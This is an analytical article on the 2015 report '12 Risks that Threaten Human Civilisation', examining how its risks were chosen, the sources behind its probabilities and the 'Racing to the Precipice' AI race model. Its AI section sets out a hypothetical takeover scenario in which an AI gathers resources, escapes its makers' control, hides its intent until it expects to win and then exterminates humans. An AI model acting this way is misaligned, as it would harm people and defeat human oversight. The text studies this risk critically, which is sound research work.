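# 12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation: the 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation and the Future of Humanity Institute

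## What is the report, and how did it choose its twelve risks?

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, is a report of some 200 pages about dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone alive. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, published it in Stockholm in February 2015. The report covers twelve dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. It gives a rough probability for most of them and makes ten proposals for dealing with them internationally. Pamlin and Armstrong knew of no earlier list of this kind drawn from the scientific literature.

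### Who made it

László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) gave 500 million Swedish kronor to create the foundation in 2012, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He was born in Budapest, gave up law, became a professional illusionist, fled to Sweden in 1956 and grew rich on the stock market. In *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, Szombatfalvy (2009) had already assessed the worst threats to humanity and looked for ways to overcome them. Pamlin and Armstrong credit his work as the basis of theirs on the first page of their report.

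In his preface to the 2015 report, Szombatfalvy asks how high a probability of global catastrophe people are prepared to accept, and complains that politicians have never addressed the question. He blames scientists and the media for concentrating on the most likely outcomes, and also blames the lack of any global body that could make the decisions. The foundation's main cause was the need for such a body. Its statement of purpose, in the separate executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, calls for an international body with the power to decide. The statement lists climate change, other environmental damage and political violence as the foundation's chief concerns, but does not mention AI.

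The other partner, the Future of Humanity Institute, was a research group at Oxford University that studied AI among other subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. Armstrong was a research fellow there and had co-written a 2012 paper on how to control an AI that only answers questions. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

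Armstrong wrote the long chapter on the twelve risks. Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, directed that work and wrote and edited everything else. Seth Baum, executive director of a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, led the literature review and helped develop the method for selecting the risks. Baum lists $55,000 in grants from the foundation to his institute in 2015, for work on nuclear risk and a quarterly risk report.

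*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* is openly meant to be more than an assessment. Its four goals, listed on pages 38 and 39, are to make decision-makers acknowledge that such risks exist, to inspire them with examples of people already addressing the risks, to connect groups that rarely meet, and to deliver strategies. These goals shaped the list, because including a risk that nobody can do anything about would not help the report prompt action.

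### What "infinite" means

Pamlin and Armstrong define an infinite impact on page 40 as an outcome in which civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, or in which all human life ends. They use "infinite" in a non-mathematical sense, to warn that the usual methods of managing risk, such as trial and error or cost-benefit analysis, stop working when nobody is left to learn from mistakes or to benefit.

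The report defines civilisation collapse as a drastic, worldwide and lasting fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity, a definition adapted from the writer Jared Diamond. An endnote has "and/or" where the main text has "and", which makes the definition much looser, because a lasting loss of economic complexity with few deaths would then count as a collapse.

The report chose its twelve risks because they could reach what it calls the "infinite impact threshold", meaning damage large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to civilisation collapse and then to an infinite impact. Experts at a workshop in Oxford suggested the quick death of two billion people as a tentative figure for this threshold. An endnote puts the dead of the Second World War at 40 to 71 million, or at most 3.1% of the world's population. The report acknowledges on page 58 that none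 of the twelve risks is likely to produce an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot.

*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* uses the term "infinite" rather than Bostrom's "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The report says that Bostrom's concept inspired its category, but it gives several reasons for choosing a different name. Academics also use "existential" for what affects one person's life, and those who use it in Bostrom's sense are a small group with a particular interest in future technologies. The new category was also meant to be narrower and to serve policymakers, so it was limited to risks that people can reduce and needed an agreed method for deciding what belongs. The word "infinite" also draws attention to the problems such risks cause in economics. The report considers another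 term, "global catastrophic risk", too vague because it could cover anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation.

A diagram on page 48 shows the result as three nested circles, with global catastrophic risks outermost, existential risks inside them and the twelve risks in the middle. The definitions don't fit this nesting exactly, because a disaster that killed two billion people and was followed by a full recovery would cross the infinite threshold without being an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Usage outside the report also varied. In March 2015, Baum (2015) explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, that his institute used "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what others meant by existential risk. Pamlin and Armstrong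 called their own term the "least bad" choice in some areas, preferred "xrisks" or "human risk of ruin" in others, and left the naming to other people.

### What would it cost to lose everyone?

The report calculates a finite cost for human extinction to show why "infinite" might be a fair approximation. It starts with the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, in which the American judge Richard Posner valued a life at $50,000. At that value, the extinction of six billion people would cost $300 trillion, which Posner doubled to $600 trillion to account for all future generations.

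Pamlin and Armstrong count future generations in full. They assume that humanity lasts another 50 million years, that people live for 100 years and that the population stays at six billion. They value a life at $28 million, a figure Posner had suggested for catastrophic risks based on what people will pay to avoid a plane crash.

- 50 million years ÷ 100 years = 500,000 generations
- 500,000 × 6 billion people = 3 quadrillion lives (3 × 10¹⁵)
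- 3 × 10¹⁵ × $28 million = $8.4 × 10²², or $84 sextillion

The figure of $86 sextillion on page 44 comes from a multiplication error, but this hardly matters because the result depends far more on the first assumption, how long humanity could survive. The report gives one to ten million years as the typical life of a successful species and a billion years as the time for which the Earth stays habitable. Using one billion years instead of one million makes the result a thousand times larger.

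The sum also deliberately leaves out discounting, the usual practice of valuing future benefits less than present ones. The report argues that discounting makes sense when money invested today can make later generations better off, but that if there are no later generations, there is nobody to compensate.

If all this is granted, ordinary cost-benefit analysis does break down. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $84 sextillion has an expected cost of $84 quadrillion, which is 280 times the price Posner put on everyone alive. Almost any precaution would be worth its cost. But the $84 sextillion is the same for every risk that ends in extinction, so it can't be used to choose between precautions. Priorities have to depend on how probable each risk is and how much can be done about it.

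### From 178 publications to twelve risks

*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* describes its method as a triangulation of a literature review, a survey of organisations and two expert workshops. Pages 49 to 57 explain the method in more detail than most lists of global risks provide. The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*, probably the best-known of these lists, asked people to score risks from 1 to 4 without defining the numbers.

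The literature review began with keyword searches in two academic databases, and the keywords were a problem in themselves. "Existential risk" brought up business papers, and "human extinction" brought up research on memory. "Global catastrophe" worked better. By following references from the leading works, the reviewers arrived at 178 books, articles and reports. Among the publications they found 40 surveys, meaning works that discuss at least three global dangers, but only 22 were available when the time came to code them. They also coded ten editions of the *Global Risks Report* and counted these as a single source. (It is not clear whether the ten are part of the 40. The report's breakdown by type adds up to only 30, which suggests that they are, and that eight surveys went unread.)

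The coding produced 34 candidate risks. The reviewers deliberately used broad criteria. They counted a danger if a publication raised it as a challenge anywhere, and they counted a general discussion of nuclear weapons as a mention of nuclear war. They then did the same for organisations, cutting a first list of 180 to 19 that worked on several dangers. Climate change and nuclear war were the most common, with 13 organisations each, followed by pandemics with 12.

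The workshops took place on 14 January 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute and the next day at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. Participants could add or remove risks. They removed none and added global system collapse, a worldwide breakdown of the economy or society.

Candidate risks also had to pass three filters. The impact had to be large enough, which ruled out tsunamis, past genocides and chemical pollution. People had to be able to influence either the probability or the damage, which ruled out nearby gamma-ray bursts. And the risk could not be part of another risk on the list, which is why population growth appears only as a contributor to climate change and ecological damage. The survey counts below come from the chart on page 51.

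| Category | Risk | Surveys mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Extreme climate change | 21 |
| Current | Nuclear war | 18 |
| Current | Global pandemic | 17 |
| Current | Ecological catastrophe | 11 |
| Current | Global system collapse | 7 (as "system failure") |
| Exogenous | Major asteroid impact | 14 |
| Exogenous | Supervolcano | 14 |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology | 13 (as "genetic engineering") |
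| Emerging | Nanotechnology | 13 |
| Emerging | Artificial intelligence | 11 |
| Emerging | Unknown consequences | 1 (as "unknown") |
| Global policy | Future bad global governance | 8 (as "government failure") |

Current risks can already result from today's decisions. Exogenous risks start outside human control, though people can prepare for them. Emerging risks come from technologies that are not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat but probably soon will be. The last category contains one risk, which covers both a failure to solve major problems and a government that makes things worse, such as a global dictatorship. The report lists the risks by category rather than ranking them, and the order within a category can vary. For example, the table of contents puts ecological catastrophe before pandemics, but the list on page 55 puts it after.

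### Did the method produce the list?

The report only partly based its choice on how many surveys mentioned each danger. Thirteen dangers came up in ten or more of the surveys, and nine of them got their own entries. The other four were biodiversity loss (15 mentions), high-energy physics (13), resource depletion (13) and chemical pollution (11). The report also included three dangers with fewer than ten mentions, one of which had only one. It is reasonable to overrule the count, which measures how often people write about a danger and is a poor guide to how bad it is. But the selection then depends on the report's own judgement, which is sometimes poorly supported.

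The physics risk is that an experiment in a particle accelerator could create a black hole or some other object that destroys the planet. More surveys mentioned this risk than mentioned AI, yet AI got its own section and physics went into "unknown consequences". The report's stated reason, on page 56, is that the probability is low. But low probability is not one of its three filters, and it kept large asteroids, which by its own account hit the Earth about once in twenty million years. The danger is not unknown either, since the report cites a 2003 safety study of it from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The report could have pointed out that hardly any of the 19 organisations worked on physics risks, but it does not.

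Global system collapse made the list on expert opinion. On page 48, the report describes its twelve risks as ones for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact. But on page 55 it admits that little research could verify what a system collapse would do, and that it remained unclear which parts of the economic and political system would have to fail. Workshop participants agreed to include it anyway. It may well belong on the list, because the world's finance, food and power networks depend so tightly on each other. Another of the twelve, "unknown consequences", can hardly meet the page 48 standard at all.

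The report also defines its size filter loosely. On page 45, the threshold is the quick death of two billion people. On page 56, where the report explains its exclusions, it is two billion people "negatively affected", which a deep worldwide recession might satisfy. The report still dismisses fiscal crises and unemployment as being of another magnitude, so the second threshold presumably also refers to deaths, but the text does not make this clear.

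The three methods were less independent than the word "triangulation" implies. The reviewers found organisations through a directory that Baum's institute publishes, and the final 19 organisations include both that institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Of the 17 people at the Oxford workshop, eight came from the Future of Humanity Institute, two from Baum's institute and one from the foundation. The timetable gave them an hour for the current risks, an hour for the emerging ones and half an hour for everything else. These people knew the field as well as anyone, so their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among people with no ties to one another would have been.

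Pamlin and Armstrong's reply to much of this is that the list on page 55 is an initial one. They expected to add risks as new studies appeared and to drop others once people had made them less likely or less harmful. That is a good answer to the complaint that a particular danger is missing. It is less convincing for system collapse and physics, because they already had the evidence they needed to apply their own rules.

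## Where do its probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The probabilities are in chapter 5 of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (pages 142 to 169). Pamlin wrote the chapter because people interested in the subject asked about likelihood more than anything else, and because he suspected that a lack of numbers was one reason so few others took an interest. He collected the best existing estimates he could find, which the executive summary calls "placeholder estimates". The project's next phase was supposed to refine them with expert elicitation (a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities and combining their answers), simulations and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to the smaller failures that could cause it).

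Most risks have two probabilities, one for crossing the infinite threshold and one for an infinite impact. They cover the next 100 years, except for climate change, where they cover 200 because warming does its damage slowly. The last column, which is not in the original, is the second probability divided by the first.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance that a threshold event ends in infinite impact |
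|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | none given | – |
| Global system collapse | none given | none given | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
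| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 1 in 1 |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Future bad global governance | none given | none given | – |

Pamlin preferred a century to a single year because small yearly risks add up. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a hundred years. An insurer looking only one year ahead could ignore every risk in the table. Even a 10% risk over a century, the top of the range for AI, is only about 1 in 1,000 per year, and one common rule requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. Pamlin thinks such a short horizon could even add to the danger, if companies reduce their short-term risks in ways that increase the long-term ones.

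### Three ratings for each number

The report also rates every risk on three four-step scales. The first shows how much anyone understands of the sequence of events between today and an infinite impact, from none to all. The second shows how much of the data needed to estimate the probability of each step exists. The third shows what kind of estimate Pamlin could find: none, experts' best guesses, calculations with large uncertainty, or calculations with small uncertainty.

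Asteroids rate well because the sequence of events is simple and astronomers publish their methods. For nuclear war the sequence is fairly clear, but much of the data is secret, such as which cities the missiles target, or concerns how particular leaders would behave under stress. A pandemic can start in an almost unlimited number of ways. According to the chapter, AI is the least understood of the risks. The chapter does not explain who assigned the ratings, or how.

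They are still one of the better things about the report. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) recommend something similar in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, first published in 2019. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body for assessing climate science, whose authors state how likely something is separately from how confident they are in that judgement.

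### What the endnotes show

Each estimate has an endnote for its sources. Most of these notes list titles but not the passage or calculation that produced the figure. The notes for ecological catastrophe and supervolcanoes are blank.

The ecological sources, listed two notes earlier, are three papers and some conversations with Johan Rockström, who ran the Stockholm Resilience Centre and sat on the board of the Global Challenges Foundation. According to the chapter, few studies look at a complete ecological collapse, so the 0.5% estimate may depend heavily on those conversations.

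The report lists no source for its supervolcano figures. It says only that existing estimates are rudimentary and based on the frequency of past eruptions. A 0.002% chance per century is one event every five million years, yet the report dates the Toba eruption, its main example of a supervolcano, to around 70,000 years ago. The figure therefore seems to rest on the assumption that another Toba would kill fewer than two billion people, which the chapter never argues for.

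For climate change, the note lists six works on emissions, warming and its effects. The closest thing to a derivation of the 5% is a remark on page 33 that IPCC research often puts the probability of impacts from warming beyond five or six degrees at between one and five percent. If the 5% comes from there, whoever chose it treated warming of that size as equivalent to two billion deaths.

The 5% nuclear figure also depends on an unstated assumption. The executive summary mentions estimates of around 10% for a nuclear conflict in the next century or so. To arrive at 5%, about half of such conflicts would have to kill two billion people. One of the sources, a 2008 article by the engineer Martin Hellman, estimates the chance of war by multiplying the probabilities of four events, each leading to the next, in a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Beard and colleagues complain that Hellman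 openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, which would make his result too low.

The estimated probability of an enormous pandemic can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ghalid Bagus, whose 2008 presentation to actuaries heads the list of sources, assumed that deaths from flu pandemics follow an exponential distribution. On this curve, every additional million deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, so enormous pandemics are extremely unlikely. Other researchers have used a power law for deaths from biological weapons. On that curve, each doubling of the death toll cuts the probability by the same factor, so enormous events remain much more likely. Both curves can fit the small pandemics on record but give very different probabilities for one that kills two billion people.

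The report bases its probabilities for synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences at least partly on a survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2008. The survey is the only source cited for unknown consequences, and the only other source for AI is a blog post and its comments. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their results should be treated with caution, because people's answers to such questions depend on which examples come easily to mind and how optimistic they are. Their institute was also a partner in the 2015 report, so the survey was not an outside source.

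More calculation would not necessarily have helped. The notes on synthetic biology contain some hard data. US government laboratories had 395 incidents between 2003 and 2009 that could have released dangerous agents, and reported seven related infections. But Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from flu research and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

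### What are the chances of recovering?

By the report's definition, an infinite impact begins with an event that crosses the threshold, which is a loss of two billion people or more. Dividing the probability of an infinite impact by the probability of crossing the threshold therefore gives the chance that the world never recovers from such an event. For a pandemic this chance is 1 in 50,000, so the report's figures imply 99.998% confidence that civilisation would eventually recover.

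The report explains the ratio for pandemics in two sentences on page 150. Unlike nuclear war or extreme climate change, disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so the survivors would be in a better position to rebuild. That is a sensible reason for a lower ratio, but it doesn't explain why the ratio should be 1 in 50,000 rather than 1 in 500. The only other ratio the report explains is the one for AI, where it makes no distinction between the two levels of damage because an AI that could cause one could probably cause the other.

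The same reasoning ought to apply to synthetic biology, where the main fear is an engineered disease. Such a disease would also leave the power stations standing, yet the implied chance of never recovering is 1 in 100, or 500 times higher than for a natural one. Chapter 5 doesn't explain the difference, though there might be a good explanation. Attackers could release several pathogens, or target a crop or some other part of the ecosystem.

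The probabilities for supervolcanoes and nuclear war are also inconsistent. The executive summary compares the effects of a super-eruption to those of a nuclear war but adds that an eruption is less likely to start firestorms, so it should be the easier disaster to recover from. Yet in the table, a super-eruption is 15 times more likely than a nuclear war to end in an infinite impact (1 in 67 against 1 in 1,000). The report also gives the probability of an infinite impact from nuclear war as 0.005% on page 148, right after stating that it can be estimated only once a war has started, because so much depends on the season and the weather.

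There is a more general reason to distrust very small numbers like these. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, or the model, or the arithmetic. The full probability has to include both cases:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

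Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument about surviving infrastructure is wrong, and that if it is wrong, 1 in 100 such pandemics would have an infinite impact. The chance of an infinite impact is then 0.99 × 1/50,000 + 0.01 × 1/100, or about 1 in 8,300. That is six times the original 1 in 50,000, and over 80% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Pamlin and Armstrong could easily have learned of this reasoning, since they thank both Ord and Sandberg for their help.

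### Checking the asteroids

Asteroids should be the easiest case, because the report calls them one of its best-understood risks. It says on page 16 that objects of 5 km or more hit the Earth about once every twenty million years, a rate that can be compared with the two figures in the table.

- 5 km or more: 100 ÷ 20 million = 0.0005% per century
- Infinite threshold: 0.01% per century, or once every million years
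- Infinite impact: 0.00013% per century, or once every 77 million years

The threshold figure is 20 times too high for asteroids of 5 km or more. It makes sense only if smaller asteroids, which hit more often, could also kill two billion people. They might, since most of the harm would come from dust blocking the sun, but the chapter doesn't specify what size of asteroid the figure refers to.

The figure for infinite impact, once every 77 million years, is about a quarter of the rate for objects of 5 km or more. It is also not far from the 66 million years since an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, so the estimate may be the frequency of impacts on that scale. If so, the ratio of 1 in 77 compares how often asteroids of two sizes hit Earth and, unlike the ratio for pandemics, has nothing to do with whether civilisation could recover.

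Even for asteroid impacts, the historical record can mislead. Beard and colleagues discuss the "anthropic shadow", which makes the past look safer than it was because nobody would be around to count a catastrophe that had prevented humans from existing. The record can also overstate the current risk. If astronomers have tracked most of the large objects and found none on course for the Earth, the risk for this century is below the long-run average.

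### Objections and replies

Chapter 5 adds to the confusion over whether the threshold means two billion people killed or affected. Its pandemic would kill two billion or more, while its ecological collapse on page 152 would leave at least two billion "suffering". According to page 168, about two billion people live in poverty today, so on the loosest reading the world may have crossed the threshold already. Pamlin presumably meant deaths throughout, but the sources may not all count deaths. One of the nuclear sources is a 2013 paper by the physician Ira Helfand about two billion people *at risk* of famine. The report calls the threshold tentative, which is fair for a first attempt, but the definition still has to stay the same from one row to the next for the rows to be comparable.

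A second problem is that the report puts calculations and guesses on one chart. The chart on page 144 plots the asteroid figure, which rests on craters and telescope surveys, on the same scale as the figure for unknown consequences, which rests on one opinion survey. Only the AI figure is given as a range. Pamlin answers that readers can use the three ratings to see which numbers to take less seriously, and he says some deserve "a large grain of salt". But the ratings don't show how wide the uncertainty is. In an endnote, the report quotes the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who argued in 1981 that a single number is not enough to describe a risk and that a family of curves is needed.

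The estimates with the least evidence behind them make up most of the total probability of an infinite impact. Without AI, the figures add up to about 0.14% (ignoring overlaps and the longer period for climate change), and unknown consequences make up roughly three quarters of that. With AI at the top of its range, the total is just over 10%. The risks with the best data, which are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, together account for about 0.015%.

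Three of the twelve risks have no estimate for an infinite impact, despite the standard set on page 48. AI and unknown consequences have estimates, but these come from a technical report and a blog post. On page 33, Pamlin defends publishing rough numbers by arguing that planners tend to behave as if the probability were zero when nobody gives an estimate. He adds that a rough figure makes it easier to see that the truth could be much higher or much lower.

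The defence supports the estimates the report gives, but it also counts against leaving three risks without one. A planner would now set the probability of risks such as system collapse and bad governance to zero.

Pamlin warned that some of the numbers could change by orders of magnitude. If any threshold figure could be ten times too high or too low, nuclear war would still be more likely than a major asteroid impact, because the gap between them is 500-fold. But synthetic biology, nanotechnology and ecological catastrophe could come out in any order, so the table can't support a ranking of those three.

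### What other researchers made of the numbers

Chapter 5 of the report mostly assembles existing estimates. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), which Pamlin and Armstrong cite in their endnotes, found that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous method suited to the task. That criticism also applies to any extinction estimates the chapter assembles.

Beard and colleagues criticised the report's "lack of a transparent methodology" for the probabilities. They suggested that the foundation could use the Delphi technique if it ever updated them. In this technique, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the report more favourably, as a complex process of literature review, workshops and individual judgement that lacked only the repeated rounds.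 That description fits the choice of the twelve risks better than it fits the probabilities. Chapter 5 does not attribute any of the probabilities to the workshops, and the executive summary lists expert elicitation as something still to do.

The report was not unusual in relying on opinion. In a review of 66 sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

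Baum, who had led the report's literature review, wrote a reply to the paper. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary on the website of Baum's institute, GCRI, stresses that the worst catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply their probability. Baum also argued that rigorous methods are harder for small teams to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off between rigour and ease of use but answered that the field could easily do better on both. Chapter 5 is a good example. A Delphi study would have taken time and money, but filling in the two blank endnotes, keeping to one definition of the threshold and writing down how each source led to its number would have taken very little of either.

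## What does it say about artificial intelligence, and how has that held up?

Armstrong covers AI on pages 120 to 125 of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. According to an endnote, he uses "AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence, which excludes the self-driving cars and share-trading programs of the time. Nobody had built such a machine, so he reasons about what would happen if somebody did.

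### From human-level AI to extinction

The argument on page 121 has four steps.

1. People could train a human-level AI for a profession and then copy it as often as they liked. It would also get faster whenever computers did. The copies could replace most human workers.
2. AIs could soon become extremely good at planning, research or social skills. If they became good at computer research, they could improve themselves, and each improvement would help with the next. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in ability.
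3. Neither its makers nor an international regulator could easily control such an AI. It would probably try to gain resources and become more intelligent whatever its original goal, because both are useful for almost anything. An AI built to prove theorems, for example, could prove more of them with more computers.
4. Unless its goals described the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it would create a world without humans, or without anything that gives human life meaning.

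Armstrong concludes that AI is unique among the twelve risks because extinction is "more likely than lesser impacts". He argues that an AI would attack people only if it expected to win, and would remain a normal part of society until then. He adds that if it could bring down civilisation, it could also kill the survivors.

This conclusion is weaker than the steps leading up to it because it assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly and can wait until it is ready. In his notes on page 123, Armstrong mentions AIs that have to attack before they are ready, and suggests that people might contain them. Such an attack could kill a great many people even if it failed.

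The second step might fail too. Armstrong takes this possibility seriously and describes two ways it could happen in an endnote. An AI might find a few easy improvements to itself and then get stuck, because the remaining problems get harder faster than it gets smarter. Or intelligence might not bring much power. Even the most socially skilled person probably couldn't persuade 99% of Britain to vote for one party, and even the cleverest scientists have to wait for their experiments. In that case there would be many AIs of different abilities, and the world would still face economic upheaval, wars fought with AI, and the dangers of whatever technologies the AIs made possible.

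Armstrong places some hope in whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy as software. He expects emulated minds to have safer goals than other AIs and to be less likely to become extremely intelligent, but more likely to suffer. His five key factors are whether emulations arrive before other AIs, how reliable AI predictions are, whether one AI dominates, how intelligent AIs become, and whether anyone can control the most intelligent ones.

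A safe AI this powerful could combat most of the other risks in the report. Armstrong thinks the outcome depends on how much effort goes into safety compared with building AI. He counted only three small organisations focused mainly on AI risk: his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and a centre at Cambridge.

Most of the works he cites for the argument come from people at the first two. They are works of theory and philosophy, understandably, since there was no such AI to experiment on. The chapter also lists six events, all from 2013, although the report came out in 2015. They include a machine-learning project at DARPA, the US defence research agency; an interview in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil discussed his plans to help Google build an AI brain; and a talk about AI safety that Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg gave at a large AI conference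 in Beijing.

### Why 0–10%?

On page 164, Pamlin gives AI the same 0–10% range for both levels of damage, because an AI able to cause one could probably cause the other. This doesn't explain why the range is 0–10%.

It also assumes that an AI *would* do what it *could* do. A war fought with AI weapons might kill two billion people and leave a world that eventually recovers. Armstrong's scenario with many AIs allows for such a war, so crossing the threshold should be more likely than an infinite impact.

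Endnote 627 lists two sources for the range. The first is the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, who asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers for superintelligent AI were:

- at least one million dead: 10%
- at least one billion dead: 5%
- human extinction: 5%

The two highest levels of harm already had the same probability here. The 10% figure applies only to the lowest level, a death toll one 2,000th of the infinite threshold. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, and warned that some might have meant zero.

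The second source is Alexander Kruel's 2013 blog post and its comments. Kruel had earlier interviewed 37 experts, and according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most of them seem to have found extinction through human-level AI implausible. Several put the probability at around 1% or lower, and one called the idea ludicrous. Perhaps the bottom of Pamlin's range comes from sceptics like these and the top from the survey, but he doesn't explain how he combined them.

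He also used the survey inconsistently. Its median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for both AI and nanotechnology weapons. The report cites the survey for both risks, but gives nanotechnology only a 0.01% chance of an infinite impact.

Pamlin admits that the only existing estimates for AI came from a small group, many of them people with "a passion for AI". Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who attended the report's Oxford workshop, ran a broader survey of 550 people between 2012 and 2014, but the results may have come too late for the report. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary (2021), technical AI researchers in the survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, while people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put it at around 20%.

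### What can a planner do with a range that includes zero?

The report's other figures for an infinite impact add up to 0.135%, and the top of the AI range is about 74 times that. The comparison is rough because three figures are missing and the one for climate change covers a longer period.

At the bottom of the range, AI needs no attention at all. At the top, it deserves more than everything else on the list. The report doesn't say how likely either end is, so a planner has to decide. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 1 in 74 chance that 10% is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero:

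1/74 × 10% = 0.135%

Even then, the probability of AI causing an infinite impact would be as high as the combined probability for the eight other risks that have figures. The range is therefore a reason to put AI first, unless one is almost certain that the danger is negligible, but it helps very little in deciding how much to spend.

The AI pages also fit badly with the report's statement that none of its risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact. The statement describes a first shock that destabilises society, followed by a long decline, whereas Pamlin expects a successful AI to escape control "very rapidly" and Armstrong expects it to finish what it starts. Because the statement is about how disasters unfold, the mismatch remains even if a 10% risk counts as unlikely, and the report should have made an exception for AI.

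### The arms-race model

Since nobody could describe the path to a dangerous AI, Pamlin suggests on page 164 that working on general factors might be the only way to reduce the risk. He names two, "Capability" and "Compatible goals". His endnote cites a paper about competition between developers, where similar headings refer to how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and to whether rival teams want the same things. Most readers would instead assume that the terms mean how capable the AI is and whether its goals suit humanity.

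*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is also one of the chapter's six events, though the chapter names Armstrong as its first author only in an endnote. It describes several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

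A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

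- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both make it worse. The paper derives similar formulas for two other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

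| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge is harmful because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut it too.

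The 2015 chapter reports that the outcome is safer with fewer teams, less enmity and less knowledge of progress, but it omits two exceptions. When enmity is low, complete openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as the last row shows. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

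Later work supports part of this model. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), stated in its title, fits the model's account of weak teams. There are also many competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, though not all of them would have had a realistic chance of winning.

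The benefits of ignorance look more doubtful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that try to slow down together while each can hide its latest progress for a time. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues had noted in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. But the teams in their model have no agreement to break, so it can't be used to compare this drawback of secrecy with its benefits.

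The teams in the 2013 model also have to race, and can choose only how careful to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, the model is too pessimistic because it leaves out the safest choice.

### How the claims look in 2026

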